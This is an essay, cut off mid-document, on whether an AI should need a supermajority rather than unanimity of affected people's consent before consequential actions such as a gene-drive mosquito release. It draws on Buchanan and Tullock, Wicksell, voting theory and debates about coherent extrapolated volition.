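# Supermajority thresholds as an alternative to unanimity for consequential AI decisions

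## What is at issue when an AI needs people's agreement before it acts?

A supermajority threshold is a rule that lets a proposal go ahead only if a fixed share of people, more than half but less than all, agree to it. Many countries amend their constitutions this way. The same kind of rule could require a powerful AI to get the agreement of a certain share of the people affected before it did something that affected a great many. Requiring only a simple majority would let the larger group turn the AI against the smaller one, while requiring unanimity would let one person stop anything. A threshold between the two might avoid both problems, perhaps with the help of some rights that no vote can override.

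The share of people who must agree matters a great deal when the decision is whether to release gene-drive mosquitoes. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, nearly all of them in Africa and most of them small children, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. One possible remedy is the gene drive, a genetic change designed so that far more offspring inherit it than normally would. The change can become common in a mosquito population within relatively few generations, and the population then either collapses or can no longer transmit the parasite. In laboratory cages and large indoor enclosures, modest releases have devastated captive populations of Africa's main malaria carriers, but nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa. The drive's great advantage over nets and sprays, which someone must pay for every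 year, is that it keeps itself going, but this also means a community could not easily reverse its decision after a release.

A community has to decide as a whole whether to accept gene drive mosquitoes because residents can't opt out individually, as they could from a vaccine trial, according to *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research*. World Health Organization guidance likewise asks for "community authorisation" of a release instead of individual consent. But Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues (2021) report in *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* that researchers have no agreed definition of community authorisation. Their workshop also could not settle where a community ends when the organism keeps spreading.

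Suppose an AI has designed such a drive and could release it without help, but must first get the agreement of the people who live where the mosquitoes would spread. Of the 100 million people there, 83 million agree. A year later, after better trial data and much debate, 94 million agree.

| Rule | How many must agree | Smallest group that can block | With 83 million in favour | With 94 million in favour |
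|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 50,000,001 | 50,000,000 | Release | Release |
| 90% | 90,000,000 | 10,000,001 | No release | Release |
| 99% | 99,000,000 | 1,000,001 | No release | No release |
| Unanimity | 100,000,000 | 1 | No release | No release |

The threshold, *q*, is the share of people who must agree before the action goes ahead. The share in favour, *s*, is the share who do agree. Under a supermajority rule, the AI acts when *s* is at least *q*; a simple majority requires *s* above one half, and unanimity requires *s* = 1. Thresholds close to 100%, such as 95% or 99%, are called near-unanimity. Because *s* is a share of everyone counted, never answering has the same effect as refusing. The blocking minority is the smallest group whose refusal stops the action, and it shrinks quickly as *q* rises.

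The default is what happens when too few people agree. Usually the AI does not act, which in the case of a gene-drive release against malaria means that the disease continues. Think Global Health complains that some campaigners describe the risks of gene drives vividly but barely mention the risks of doing nothing. A voting rule that defaults to inaction is similarly tilted, because supporters of the release must gather signatures while opponents don't have to do anything.

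A hold-out is a person or group that blocks an action by withholding consent. Some hold-outs are sincere, such as a farmer who fears what else the mosquitoes may do to the land. Others would accept the release but withhold their signature to get a road or a clinic in return. A count of who has consented doesn't distinguish between the two. Something close to a hold-out occurred in Burkina Faso in August 2025, when the authorities suspended the work of Target Malaria, a research consortium, after a small release of modified male mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. The project had biosafety approval, environmental approval and the local community's agreement, but not the continuing consent of the one body that could shut it down.

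Majority domination, the opposite failure, occurs when those who can meet the threshold use it to impose serious losses on the rest. Releasing mosquitoes over the objections of 17 million people is at most a mild case, since the winners run the same risks as the losers. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a much more severe one, in which an AI must choose whichever option beats every other option in a head-to-head vote (the Condorcet criterion). If 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as badly as it could, the AI does so. In ordinary politics, a majority with such a weak preference would drop the idea because persecution risks civil war, but an AI powerful enough to guarantee victory removes that risk.

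The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described both failures as costs in 1962. External cost is the loss a person expects from decisions that go against their wishes. Decision cost is the time and bargaining it takes to get enough people to agree, plus the agreements that are missed. Raising the threshold lowers the first and increases the second. A protected right, by contrast, is an interest of one individual that others, however many, may not override without that individual's consent. Such a right would rule out Cederborg's 51% case at any threshold.

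### Votes, predictions and principles

In the mosquito example, somebody asks people about one action and counts the answers. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats such authorisation as a first step in the collective control of AI. It can range from a yes-or-no vote before development begins to conditional approval. For example, people might accept software that filters job applications only if its developers can show that its bias is low. The paper also calls for a separate authorisation for each use, since someone may accept a system for one purpose and refuse it for another.

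How much support an AI decision needs is an open question. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a study of how a society might consent to some options and rule out others, adopts the principle that an option with only a few supporters should fail, but leaves what counts as "sufficient" support to depend on the application. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) requires every stakeholder to find a decision acceptable before it is deployed. An algorithm questions the stakeholders until it either finds a decision they all accept, possibly a randomised one, or establishes that there is none. Requiring unanimity seems reasonable when the stakeholders are a safety team, a compliance office and a regulator, but it is much less clear that it makes sense for the population of a continent.

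Nobody can poll 100 million people about every decision an AI might face in a day, so an AI could instead predict what they would say, estimate *s* from those predictions and compare the estimate with *q*. Its decision would then depend on the estimate. A resident whom the AI counts as agreeing has not actually agreed, and may never learn that there was a decision to make.

People might also choose the principles on which developers train a model, and leave particular actions to the model. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) favours this for a general-purpose model's basic safety constitution, where a single text has to serve a very broad public. A representative public, rather than a small group of developers, would shape the text using tools such as Polis, which maps opinion and looks for points that opposed groups share. In the mosquito case, people would have voted, perhaps years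 earlier, on a principle such as "make no irreversible change to an ecosystem without asking those who live in it", rather than on the release itself, and the model would judge whether the release fell under that principle. One vote covers many decisions, which saves effort, but voters have to guess what actions the principle will lead to.

In practice these arrangements can overlap. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes work by Koster and colleagues in which AI agents learned from data on people's behavior and preferences and proposed new rules, and real people then voted on the results. The paper lists balancing majority rule with protecting minorities among the problems such methods still face.

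### Acting only where wishes agree

Much of the AI discussion starts from a proposal that relies on prediction. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and had become more like the people we would like to be. It starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would give him what he asked for but not what he wanted. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this distinction to the whole species and its future.

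"Extrapolated" means working out what people would wish if they were better informed, and "coherent" means that the AI acts only where those wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that counts all currently existing humans, gives an example of each case. The AI should stop another machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want it to, but it should stay out of the choice of pizza toppings, because people would still disagree about them. If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

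CEV has no fixed threshold *q*, and coherence is explicitly not a majority vote. A threshold counts only how many people agree, whereas CEV also considers how much they care, so a weak, confused preference among 60% of humanity might give way to a strong, clear one among 10%. The agreement required also depends on the kind of act. Ruling something out takes less agreement than bringing something specific about, and the narrower the future the AI would steer towards, the more agreement it needs. Yudkowsky writes that the process should be "conservative about saying 'yes'" while listening carefully for "no". A gene-drive release is a specific and lasting act, so it would presumably need a lot of agreement.

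### Can an AI act so that nobody loses?

Giving weight to strong feelings protects minorities who badly want to avoid a harm, but it can also reward people who badly want to cause one. In a later version of CEV, each person had a delegate in a negotiation, and the delegates bargained as if a lottery would settle the vote. Under a lottery, a 51% bloc might lose, so it has to take the other 49% seriously. Cederborg pointed out that this also gives a lot of bargaining power to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt everybody else, because the others will make large concessions to avoid that person's victory.

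In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts the objection and illustrates it with numbers. Suppose 1% of people want to create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If the other 99% all want the same Heaven, and Heaven is worth 1 to each of them, then the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would do better to give the whole future to the 1% in exchange for a promise of no Hell.

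One way to repair this is to rule out harmful options and let the delegates bargain only over Pareto improvements, changes that leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off. *A list of core AI safety problems*, by the researcher who writes as Davidad, had set a similar aim, that any plan to use powerful AI to change the world's course should come "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". A strict rule that no one may lose amounts to the unanimity rule with honest voters, because each person consents to whatever leaves them no worse off in their own judgment and vetoes everything else.

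Cederborg argues that a rule requiring unanimous agreement would leave a powerful AI with no acceptable option, because among billions of people, every possible action would make things worse for someone, and so would inaction.

Even with only two people, there may be no action that both would accept. Suppose Bob regards Dave as a heretic, believes that anyone with the power to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and would rather have no powerful AI in the world than one that shirks this duty. If the AI punishes Dave, Dave loses. If it ends malaria and leaves Dave in peace, Bob loses, because an AI that Bob considers wicked is now shaping the world. If it does nothing, Bob still loses, because Dave goes unpunished. A share of the gains would not satisfy Bob, because the objection is not about material goods. Considering more actions would not help either, because no action can suit both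 people when one insists on something the other refuses. The same conflict can arise without hatred, for example if two believers want the same ancient stones returned to different temples and each would rather have no AI than one that failed to restore the right temple.

This deadlock is harder to resolve than the case of the villager who wants a clinic, because the disagreement is sincere and bargaining cannot remove it. It assumes that at least one person like Bob exists and would keep his view after learning more and thinking longer. That seems a fairly safe assumption among eight billion people, though extrapolation might well change the views of many such people. Treating Bob's displeasure at Dave's good fortune as a loss is more contestable, since economists who call a tax reform a Pareto improvement do not normally consider whether anyone is upset that heretics will be richer.

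The result depends on the default used for comparison. If the default is a world in which nobody built the AI, Bob loses even when the AI sits idle. If it is a world that already contains the idle AI, doing nothing passes trivially and only the other actions are in doubt. The result also depends on whom the rule counts. Leaving out Bob, or just his wishes about Dave, could allow many more actions, but it would let someone decide whose objections do not matter.

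Davidad's wording allowed for some people to be left worse off, since a plan only had to come "as close as possible" to a Pareto improvement. A threshold sets a limit on how many people that can be, which is 80 million if the threshold is 99% of eight billion people.

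## How did Buchanan and Tullock weigh the cost of deciding against the harm to the outvoted?

Anyone who accepts a limit like that still has to pick the number, and 1% of humanity is no more obvious than 5% or a third. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) proposed a way to pick it. They imagined one person, selfish or not, who chooses a voting rule for a group without knowing what the group will later vote on. That person estimates the external cost and the decision cost for each possible threshold, then chooses the threshold with the lowest total.

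### Two costs that move in opposite directions

In the book's sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock write the external cost as a function, C = f(Nₐ). C is the present value of the losses that one person expects from other people's actions, and Nₐ is the number of the group's N members who must agree before the group acts. The threshold, *q*, is Nₐ divided by N.

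Suppose any single resident of a town can order road repairs and the town pays for them out of property tax. Each resident gets the whole benefit of a smoother street but pays only a small share of the bill, so everyone orders repairs and the town spends far too much on roads. If two residents must agree on each order, a given taxpayer will object to fewer orders, and to fewer still if three must agree. The external cost, meaning the harm a taxpayer expects from other people's decisions, keeps falling as the required number rises. It reaches zero only at unanimity, because until then everyone has some chance of being outvoted.

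Under unanimity, a group can still approve actions that don't help everyone directly, because the winners can pay the losers. *The Rule of Unanimity*, the book's next chapter, gives the example of a factory whose smoke dirties a neighbourhood. The neighbours could tax themselves to buy the owner a smoke filter, and everyone, including the owner, would vote for the plan. Buchanan and Tullock add that if no such deal is possible even when bargaining costs nothing, the smoke is not a real external cost. That seems to go too far, because poor neighbours may suffer badly from the smoke and still be unable to pay enough to stop it.

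The decision cost rises with the threshold, slowly at first and then very fast. When a proposal needs few supporters, its organisers can drop anyone who asks too much and approach someone else. Under unanimity they need everyone, so each voter has "a monopoly of an essential resource (that is, his consent)" and can try to get the entire gain in return for it. The most stubborn people therefore do best. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that the cost of unanimity in a large group might approach infinity once missed deals are included.

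People can still suffer under unanimity, even though its external cost is zero. If one objector blocks a gene-drive release that would have ended malaria in a region, the deaths that follow count as part of the decision cost, because they result from the failure to reach agreement.

The cost of deciding drops sharply when the rule requires slightly less than unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock explain why in chapter 8 by comparing two groups that each need 51 members to agree. In a club of 51, every member can hold out. In a council of 100, a member who holds out gains little, because the organisers can recruit one of the 49 people outside the coalition instead. They give the example of the "20 per cent protest rule" in some towns, which let a fifth of the property owners near a site stop a change in its permitted use. An owner who turned down fair compensation in the hope of more would risk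 finding too few allies to make up the fifth, and so getting nothing. The consent of 80% of the owners is therefore much easier to get than the consent of all of them. Buchanan and Tullock base this argument on the logic of bargaining, and do not measure in the chapter how steep the drop is.

### The threshold with the lowest total

Buchanan and Tullock drew their two curves without giving formulas, so the simple ones here are only illustrations with about the right shape. The external cost is *a*(1 − *q*), where *a* is the loss a person expects if anyone can act for the group. The decision cost is *bq*/(1 − *q*), which equals *b* when *q* is one half, so *b* is the cost of getting half the people to agree. As *q* approaches 1, the external cost falls to zero and the decision cost grows without limit.

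Raising the threshold slightly changes the total at a rate of −a + b/(1 − *q*)². The total is lowest where this rate is zero, which means that (1 − *q*)² = b/a, or

*q* = 1 − √(b/a).

The table sets *a* at 100 and lets *b* vary.

| b/a | Best threshold | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 1/25 | 80% | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| 1/100 | 90% | 10 | 9 | 19 |
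| 1/10,000 | 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

Near-unanimity makes sense only when the cost of deciding is very low relative to the harm to the outvoted. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% cuts the share of people who can be outvoted from 10% to 1%, but it is worth doing only if the cost of deciding falls by a factor of 100 relative to that harm.

Setting the threshold too high is also more dangerous than setting it too low. When b/a is 1/100, the best threshold is 90%, with a total cost of 19. The total would be 24 at a threshold of 80%, about 51 with a simple majority, and 100 at a threshold of 99%. Someone unsure how hard agreement will be therefore has a reason to stay well below 100%, at least if the decision cost does climb that steeply near 100%. Other cost formulas would give other percentages.

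Both costs depend on more than the threshold. If a law has to treat everyone alike, the majority can't easily put its burdens on a few people, so the external cost is lower at every threshold and a lower threshold will do. Decisions that redefine people's rights can do much more damage, so Buchanan and Tullock expected people to insist on something close to unanimity for them. In their view, a person thinking ahead would therefore want different thresholds for different kinds of decisions.

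### When the group should not decide at all

Even at its lowest, the total cost of deciding together may be higher than the cost of leaving a matter to individuals. Leaving it to individuals has a cost because they neglect things that affect their neighbours. Buchanan and Tullock's examples include people who don't educate their children enough and people who don't clear mosquito-breeding places from their land. In their account, a person supports collective action only where the total cost of deciding together is lower than the cost of this neglect.

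The last diagram of chapter 6 uses this to show a range of acceptable thresholds. In the mosquito illustration, with *a* at 100 and *b* at 1, suppose that leaving the matter alone would cost each person 24. Collective action is then worthwhile for any threshold between 80% and 95%. Below 80%, the expected harm from being outvoted makes collective action worse than living with the mosquitoes, and above 95%, the haggling does. If leaving the matter alone would cost only 15, no threshold would make collective action worthwhile, since even the best one costs 19.

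Whether a group should decide something together thus depends on the rule it would use. A person might reasonably refuse to let a simple majority control some activity but readily accept control by a nine-tenths majority. A high threshold can make people willing to decide more things together, although it makes each decision harder to reach. Buchanan and Tullock took this point from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who called such a rule "relative unanimity".

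### Wicksell's earlier version

In an 1896 essay, Wicksell proposed that parliament vote on each item of spending together with the taxes that would pay for it. Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, explains that if a project is worth more than it costs, the bill can be divided in a way that leaves everyone better off, and everyone could vote for that version. If nobody can find such a division, the project is not worth the money. Wicksell expected the state to take on more activities under this rule, because people would stop fighting useful projects once they knew they would never pay more than they had agreed to. The idea had a precedent in Sweden, where farmers had a veto over new taxes.

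Wicksell then gave up strict unanimity. In the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut*, the economist Richard Wagner writes that Wicksell settled for three quarters or seven eighths because he saw that true unanimity would protect every taxpayer but make agreement too hard to reach. Filoso (2026) explains in *The Impossible Unanimity* that a single "no" can block what nearly everyone wants, and that a veto invites blackmail. Wicksell therefore recognized both sides of the trade-off 66 years before *The Calculus of Consent*. In his retrospective on the book, Wagner counts only three citations of Wicksell but calls its debt to him self-evident. Buchanan and Tullock added the pair of cost curves, which apply to any kind of decision, and the idea of requiring unanimity for the choice of the voting rule rather than for individual laws.

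Buchanan and Tullock also left out Wicksell's condition that taxation by consent is fair only if people start from a fair distribution of property. Otherwise, Wicksell thought, it would be absurd to speak of "a just part of an unjust whole". Filoso points out that the two requirements conflict, because making the distribution fair would impose losses on the rich, who would veto it. Buchanan kept the requirement of consent and dropped the fair starting point. Any high threshold whose default is inaction has the same problem, since it protects whatever people already have, including what they should not have.

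### Is there anything special about one half?

In Buchanan and Tullock's cost model, a simple majority is one threshold among many. They write that a majority of 51 per cent "would not seem to be much preferable to 49 per cent". One half would stand out only if one of the two cost curves bent suddenly there, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it does. They regarded unanimity as the ideal and majority rule as an expedient made necessary by the cost of reaching agreement. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) disputes some readers' conclusion that Buchanan wanted to give everyone a veto. It argues that his ideal constitution lies somewhere between majority rule and unanimity, depending on how each person balances the two costs, though he may personally have preferred more restrictive rules than most people would.

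The economist Dennis Mueller later pointed out that a group with a threshold below one half can pass both a proposal and its opposite. Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013), in *The Value of Formalism*, illustrate this with a group of 100 and a threshold of 40, where a tax for street repairs passes with 43 votes and a motion to cancel it then passes with 45. Mueller therefore adds a fixed amount to the decision cost for every threshold up to one half, which usually makes a simple majority the rule with the lowest total cost. Dougherty and colleagues reply that a group can avoid the contradiction by making the decision final. For example, four of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court can agree to hear a case, and the other five cannot undo it. Even where Mueller is right, his argument applies only against thresholds of one half or less, so it gives no reason to prefer 51% to 80%.

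The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor made a more serious case for the simple majority. Suppose each person gains one unit when a vote goes their way and loses one when it doesn't. If 60 out of 100 people favour a proposal, passing it disappoints 40 people, while blocking it, as a 75% threshold would, disappoints 60. A 75% threshold disappoints the larger group whenever support falls between one half and three quarters, so a person who doesn't know which side they will be on should choose a simple majority. Rae assumed that each person was as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, report that later proofs do not need this assumption, as long as gains and losses are the same size.

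The two approaches differ in how they treat people who wanted a proposal that failed. Rae counts their loss as equal to that of people who suffer a proposal they opposed. Buchanan and Tullock count only the second group as bearing an external cost. If they count the first group's loss at all, it is as a missed deal, which falls under the cost of deciding. Rae's treatment seems fairer when doing nothing is deadly, as with malaria, and Buchanan and Tullock's seems fairer when the proposal would take something from people who were doing no harm.

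The theorem depends mainly on the condition that gains and losses match. If each opponent would lose nine times as much as each supporter would gain, a proposal does more good than harm only when it has more than nine supporters for every opponent, which is a 90% threshold. Schmitz and Tröger write that when the stakes are unequal, any supermajority rule may be the best one. The theorem also concerns only the total of gains and losses, not who receives them. If the same 40 people lose every vote, the total is still highest under majority rule, but those 40 have no reason to favor it.

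Buchanan and Tullock could also reply that Rae's voters accept or reject a fixed proposal, while real supporters can change it. A 75% threshold gives the 60 supporters a reason to compensate some of the 40, or to drop the part they most object to, until 15 more people agree. The higher threshold would then have produced a better proposal, though it would have required some bargaining. How often this happens, and how often the proposal fails instead, is an empirical question that neither argument settles.

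Schmitz and Tröger let people care more about some decisions than others. They find that majority rule remains best if people's feelings are independent of one another, or if strong support from one person makes strong support from others more likely. Majority rule may not be best when people in small minorities tend to care more than people in large majorities. In that case, it is better to follow the majority only when it is large enough, and otherwise to toss a coin. The rule uses a coin toss because Schmitz and Tröger treat neither option as the default, so their result does not directly support a rule under which the AI does nothing unless enough people agree.

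Kwiek (2012) reaches a related conclusion in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* about committees that must keep voting, at some cost, until one option gets enough support. Simple majority rule is inefficient there because it ignores how strongly members feel. A supermajority requirement shifts power from the member in the middle to members with more extreme views. This shift is welcome when the strong feelings come from people with a lot to lose, but much less so when they come from someone like Bob, who wants Dave punished.

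### Who agrees to the rule, and how?

Each person makes this calculation individually, but the group has to adopt one rule. Buchanan and Tullock expected people's choices to converge because nobody choosing a rule for many future votes can tell which of those votes they will win. They compared the situation to players settling the rules of a card game before the deal. The players may disagree about how a rule would work out, but they can't yet favor one because it suits their hand.

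To rig the rules, a person would need to foresee which issues will come up and how they would turn out, know of another rule that would serve them better on balance, and persuade everyone else to accept it. A clever person might manage most of this, but persuading everyone else is much harder, since a rule that favours one person is usually bad for somebody who also has to agree to it.

This depends on shifting coalitions, so that people who lose today can expect to win at other times. Buchanan and Tullock say their analysis has little relevance to a society with a sharp and lasting division by class, race or religion, in which one side is already stronger. The stronger side can predict that it will usually win, so it has no selfish reason to accept a rule that treats both sides equally.

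Buchanan and Tullock discuss a second difficulty, divided societies, in their eighth chapter. People who have little in common bargain harder, so agreement takes more time and effort. They also have more to fear from each other's decisions, so they insist on a higher threshold. Such a community needs near-unanimity but would find it too hard to reach, so Buchanan and Tullock advise deciding fewer things together. They thought that Sweden could sensibly handle collectively many matters that India, Switzerland or the United States should leave to private arrangements. By the same reasoning, they favour small units of government, since 51 signatures are easier to collect than 501. A decision for all of humanity would involve the largest possible group and some of its deepest divisions.

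A group also needs a rule for choosing its voting rule, then a rule for choosing that rule, and so on without end. Buchanan and Tullock stopped this regress by assuming unanimity at the last stage. In their view, the only real test of whether a rule change is an improvement is whether everyone agrees to it. They believed people could unanimously accept a rule that requires less than unanimity, just as someone may sign a contract knowing it will occasionally work against them.

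The assumption brings back the hold-out at the stage where it can do the most damage. In a note to their chapter on unanimity, Buchanan and Tullock concede that sharp differences between people could prevent agreement even on the rules. Bob, who already knows that he is Bob, would rather have no powerful AI than one that spares heretics, so he would veto any rule that might let Dave go unpunished, whether the threshold was 60% or 99%. If he did not know whether he would turn out to be Bob or Dave, he might well accept such a rule, but that agreement would be hypothetical and would not prove that the real Bob had consented.

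The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson offered another way to stop the regress. As Schmitz and Tröger describe it, a voting rule is self-stable if no alternative has enough support under that rule to replace it. Suppose that a group uses simple majority rule and 60% of its members would prefer a two-thirds rule. Simple majority rule is not self-stable, because those members can vote to replace it. The two-thirds rule would be self-stable, because the 40% who want to go back fall short of two thirds. Barberà and Jackson also studied constitutions with one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing the rules. Self-stability explains why a rule might last, but it is a weak reason to think the rule fair, since strict unanimity is self-stable whenever a single person benefits from keeping it.

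### Does unanimity pass its own test?

Buchanan and Tullock held that rules for constitutional decisions should pass only Pareto improvements and otherwise keep the status quo. Dougherty and Edward (2004), in *The Pareto Efficiency and Expected Costs of k-Majority Rules*, named this the BT criterion and asked which threshold meets it most often. They found that unanimity, the seemingly obvious answer, does worse than lower thresholds under some conditions, and that its advantage over them can be negligible in large groups.

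Unanimity can fail because voters make mistakes. Suppose a proposal would benefit all 100 members of a group, but each has an independent 1% chance of misjudging it and voting no. The chance that all 100 vote yes is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%, so a unanimity rule would reject the proposal nearly two times in three. A 90% threshold would almost never reject it, because that would take eleven mistakes at once. In a population of 100 million, the chance of a unanimous yes would be almost zero.

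Thresholds below unanimity can protect people as well as unanimity does. If 100 people are each as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, the number in favour will nearly always be close to 50 and almost never reach 70, so a 70% threshold blocks practically everything that unanimity would block. Dougherty and colleagues recount one such case, in which the external cost is roughly zero at every threshold from 70% to 100%. Buchanan and Tullock's curve, which reaches zero only at unanimity, is therefore wrong for votes of this kind. But this result depends on opinions varying independently. If 90 people have a common interest in robbing the other ten, a 70% threshold will not protect the ten, because the 90 have enough votes to meet it.

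Dougherty, Edward and Ragan then simulated a series of votes among 100 people. At the start, 35 of them stand to lose on average, 30 to break even and 35 to gain, and everyone sometimes misjudges their own interests. When a proposal fails, a more attractive one replaces it in the next round, and every round takes a little of each person's time. If the proposals improve quickly, the threshold with the lowest total cost is 95% for a typical voter and 99% for someone in the group that initially stands to lose. If each improvement is smaller than the last, these thresholds fall to 82% and 88%. They fall much further if each round takes ten times as much time.

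The best threshold depends surprisingly little on whose side a person takes. The losing group expects far more harm than the average voter but wants a threshold only a few points higher, because the harm disappears at about the same point for everyone. The exception is the group that stands to gain, which does best with any threshold up to about 60% because the first proposal poses no risk to it.

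The simulated voters vote for whatever seems good for them and do not bargain by withholding votes to get a concession such as a clinic. Buchanan and Tullock thought such bargaining made near-unanimity hard to reach, so the 95% and 99% thresholds are probably too high for any group in which hold-outs can gain by refusing to agree. Those thresholds fit better where nobody knows that their own vote is decisive.

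Two of the simulations gave stranger results. In one, each new proposal was worse than the last for half of the group and better for the rest. Raising the threshold from 40% to 50% increased the external cost, because it only delayed the vote until a more harmful version could pass. Dougherty and colleagues conclude that the losers would do best with a low threshold that let an early, milder version through, or with no collective agreement at all. But the external cost rose only at thresholds below one half. Above one half, nothing passed, so the losers were not harmed, and the cost of those thresholds was huge only because the simulation kept everyone voting for 10,000 rounds. If people can stop voting without reaching a decision, this result is a good argument for a supermajority.

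In the other, half of the members consistently underestimated how much the proposals would benefit them. Proposals that would have benefited everyone failed. This problem was worst at thresholds above about 85%, because the higher the threshold, the more the outcome depended on the most mistaken members.

### What if the curves have a different shape?

There is a single best threshold if the total cost curve is a valley with one lowest point. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, notes that this requires both curves to be convex, meaning that as the threshold rises, the external cost falls ever more slowly and the decision cost climbs ever more steeply. If both curves bend the other way, the total cost is lowest at one of the two ends, so either no collective action or full unanimity is better than every supermajority in between.

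Both bends are plausible. Buchanan and Tullock themselves drew the external cost of decisions about property rights as staying high until close to unanimity, since a person whose land is at risk gets little comfort from a rule that protects most landowners. For the decision cost, Nguyen suggests that the first supporters can be hard to find, but that people become easier to persuade when they see that most others have already agreed.

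Agreement that spreads from person to person would lower the decision cost of high thresholds, but it probably doesn't spread to the very last person. The last holdouts are people whom everyone else's example has failed to move, and some of them are waiting for a better offer. Nguyen's main example of unanimity with a low decision cost is the Communist party, where members voted together because a vote against the party line could end a career. The leadership lowered the decision cost by making refusal risky, which destroyed the protection that consent was supposed to give.

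The total can also be the same at every threshold. Nguyen considers a case in which the cost of persuading one more person always equals the harm that their agreement prevents. The group then needs some other reason to choose a threshold. An exactly constant total is unlikely, but a nearly constant one is easy to imagine, and then the choice between 80% and 85% wouldn't matter much.

### The separate case for 64%

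One argument for a supermajority, separate from the harm that a majority may inflict, is that simple majority rule can produce a voting cycle, or Condorcet cycle. Suppose that a population must choose between bed nets, vaccines and a gene drive. One third of the people rank them in that order. Another third prefer vaccines, then the gene drive, then nets, and the rest prefer the gene drive, then nets, then vaccines. Two thirds therefore prefer nets to vaccines, two thirds prefer vaccines to the gene drive, and two thirds prefer the gene drive to nets, so every choice loses to another one under simple majority rule. An AI that switched plans whenever a majority asked would never stop switching. If the voting had to end, whoever set the order of the votes could determine the result.

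A threshold above two thirds prevents this cycle, but the necessary threshold rises with the number of options. MacIver (2017) shows that N options can produce a cycle in which each option loses to the next, which wins 1 − 1/N of the vote. That share is 90% with ten options and 99% with a hundred, so no fixed supermajority rules out cycles in every case.

In 1988, the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed that a much lower threshold is enough to produce a single winner and no cycles, under certain conditions on people's preferences and how they are spread across society. *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* (Coggins and Perali, 1998) summarises this result. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) identified the average voter's favourite option as safe under a 64% rule.

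If each person's favourite policy is a point on a map, and people prefer whichever option is nearer to their own point, then everyone who prefers a rival to the average policy lies on one side of a straight line. If the points form a single cluster, dense in one place and thinning out around it, that side can hold at most 1 − 1/e of the people, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. This limit is about 63% however many dimensions the map has, so no rival can reach a 64% threshold against the average policy.

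The guarantee holds only if people's preferences form a single cloud. If 80 people want one policy and 20 want a very different one, the average lies between the two camps, and all 80 would vote to move away from it. The guarantee therefore fails in a divided society, as does Buchanan and Tullock's own analysis.

Cycles may be rare in practice even at lower thresholds. Balasko and Crès, in *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules*, found that the fraction of all possible distributions of opinion that would produce a cycle becomes very small once the threshold passes 53%. Real opinions are not a random draw from all possible ones, so this result is somewhat reassuring but doesn't guarantee that cycles will be rare. Medieval Venice may have found a similar answer by trial and error. Coggins and Perali report that the procedure it adopted in 1268 for electing the doge, its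 head of state, required a supermajority that agrees with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula.

Mueller brought the argument into Buchanan and Tullock's framework by treating cycles as a decision cost. Voting in circles wastes time, so raising the threshold above 50% can reduce decision costs at first, and Dougherty and colleagues note that the total cost is then lowest at about 64%. But a cycle needs at least three options, so a yes-or-no question, such as whether to release the mosquitoes, cannot produce one. When an AI has many plans to compare, a 64% rule could keep it from switching endlessly between them, but would leave up to 36% of the people exposed to whatever the others choose.

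## What has happened where unanimity was relaxed?

Economists have tested parts of Buchanan and Tullock's argument by having groups of students bargain over real money. Several governments and markets have given up unanimity after hold-outs made it impractical. Their experience shows what happened to the people who were then outvoted.

### Three people and £20

*Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, by Miller and Vanberg, describes the first of these experiments, in which 48 Oxford students split £20 in groups of three. Everyone proposed a division and voted on the others' proposals, and a random draw decided which proposal counted. If that proposal failed, the pot shrank by a tenth and the group tried again. Half the students needed two votes out of three to pass a proposal, and the other half needed all three.

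In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Some of that gap would exist even if nobody behaved differently, because three votes are harder to get than two. Buchanan and Tullock had made the stronger claim that a veto makes people hold out for more. To test it, Miller and Vanberg compared reactions to similar offers. About nine in ten people accepted an offer above 31% of the pot under either rule. But when an offer was worth only about what a player could expect from waiting, people rejected it 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule.

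The likely reason is that refusing is riskier under majority rule, because the other two members can make a deal without the one who refused. In the last ten periods, more than three quarters of the majority-rule proposals gave one member nothing. Under unanimity, nobody could be left out, and almost every proposal gave each member at least 30%.

The extra delay cost little in this game. A failed first round cost the group £2, so the group's average first-round loss was about 60p under unanimity and 26p under majority rule. A person left out of a majority deal lost an equal share worth £6.67, but that money went to the other two members. Someone choosing a rule without knowing who would be left out would therefore expect to earn about 11p more under majority rule. Many people would probably give up 11p to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

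### Does unanimity get worse in larger groups?

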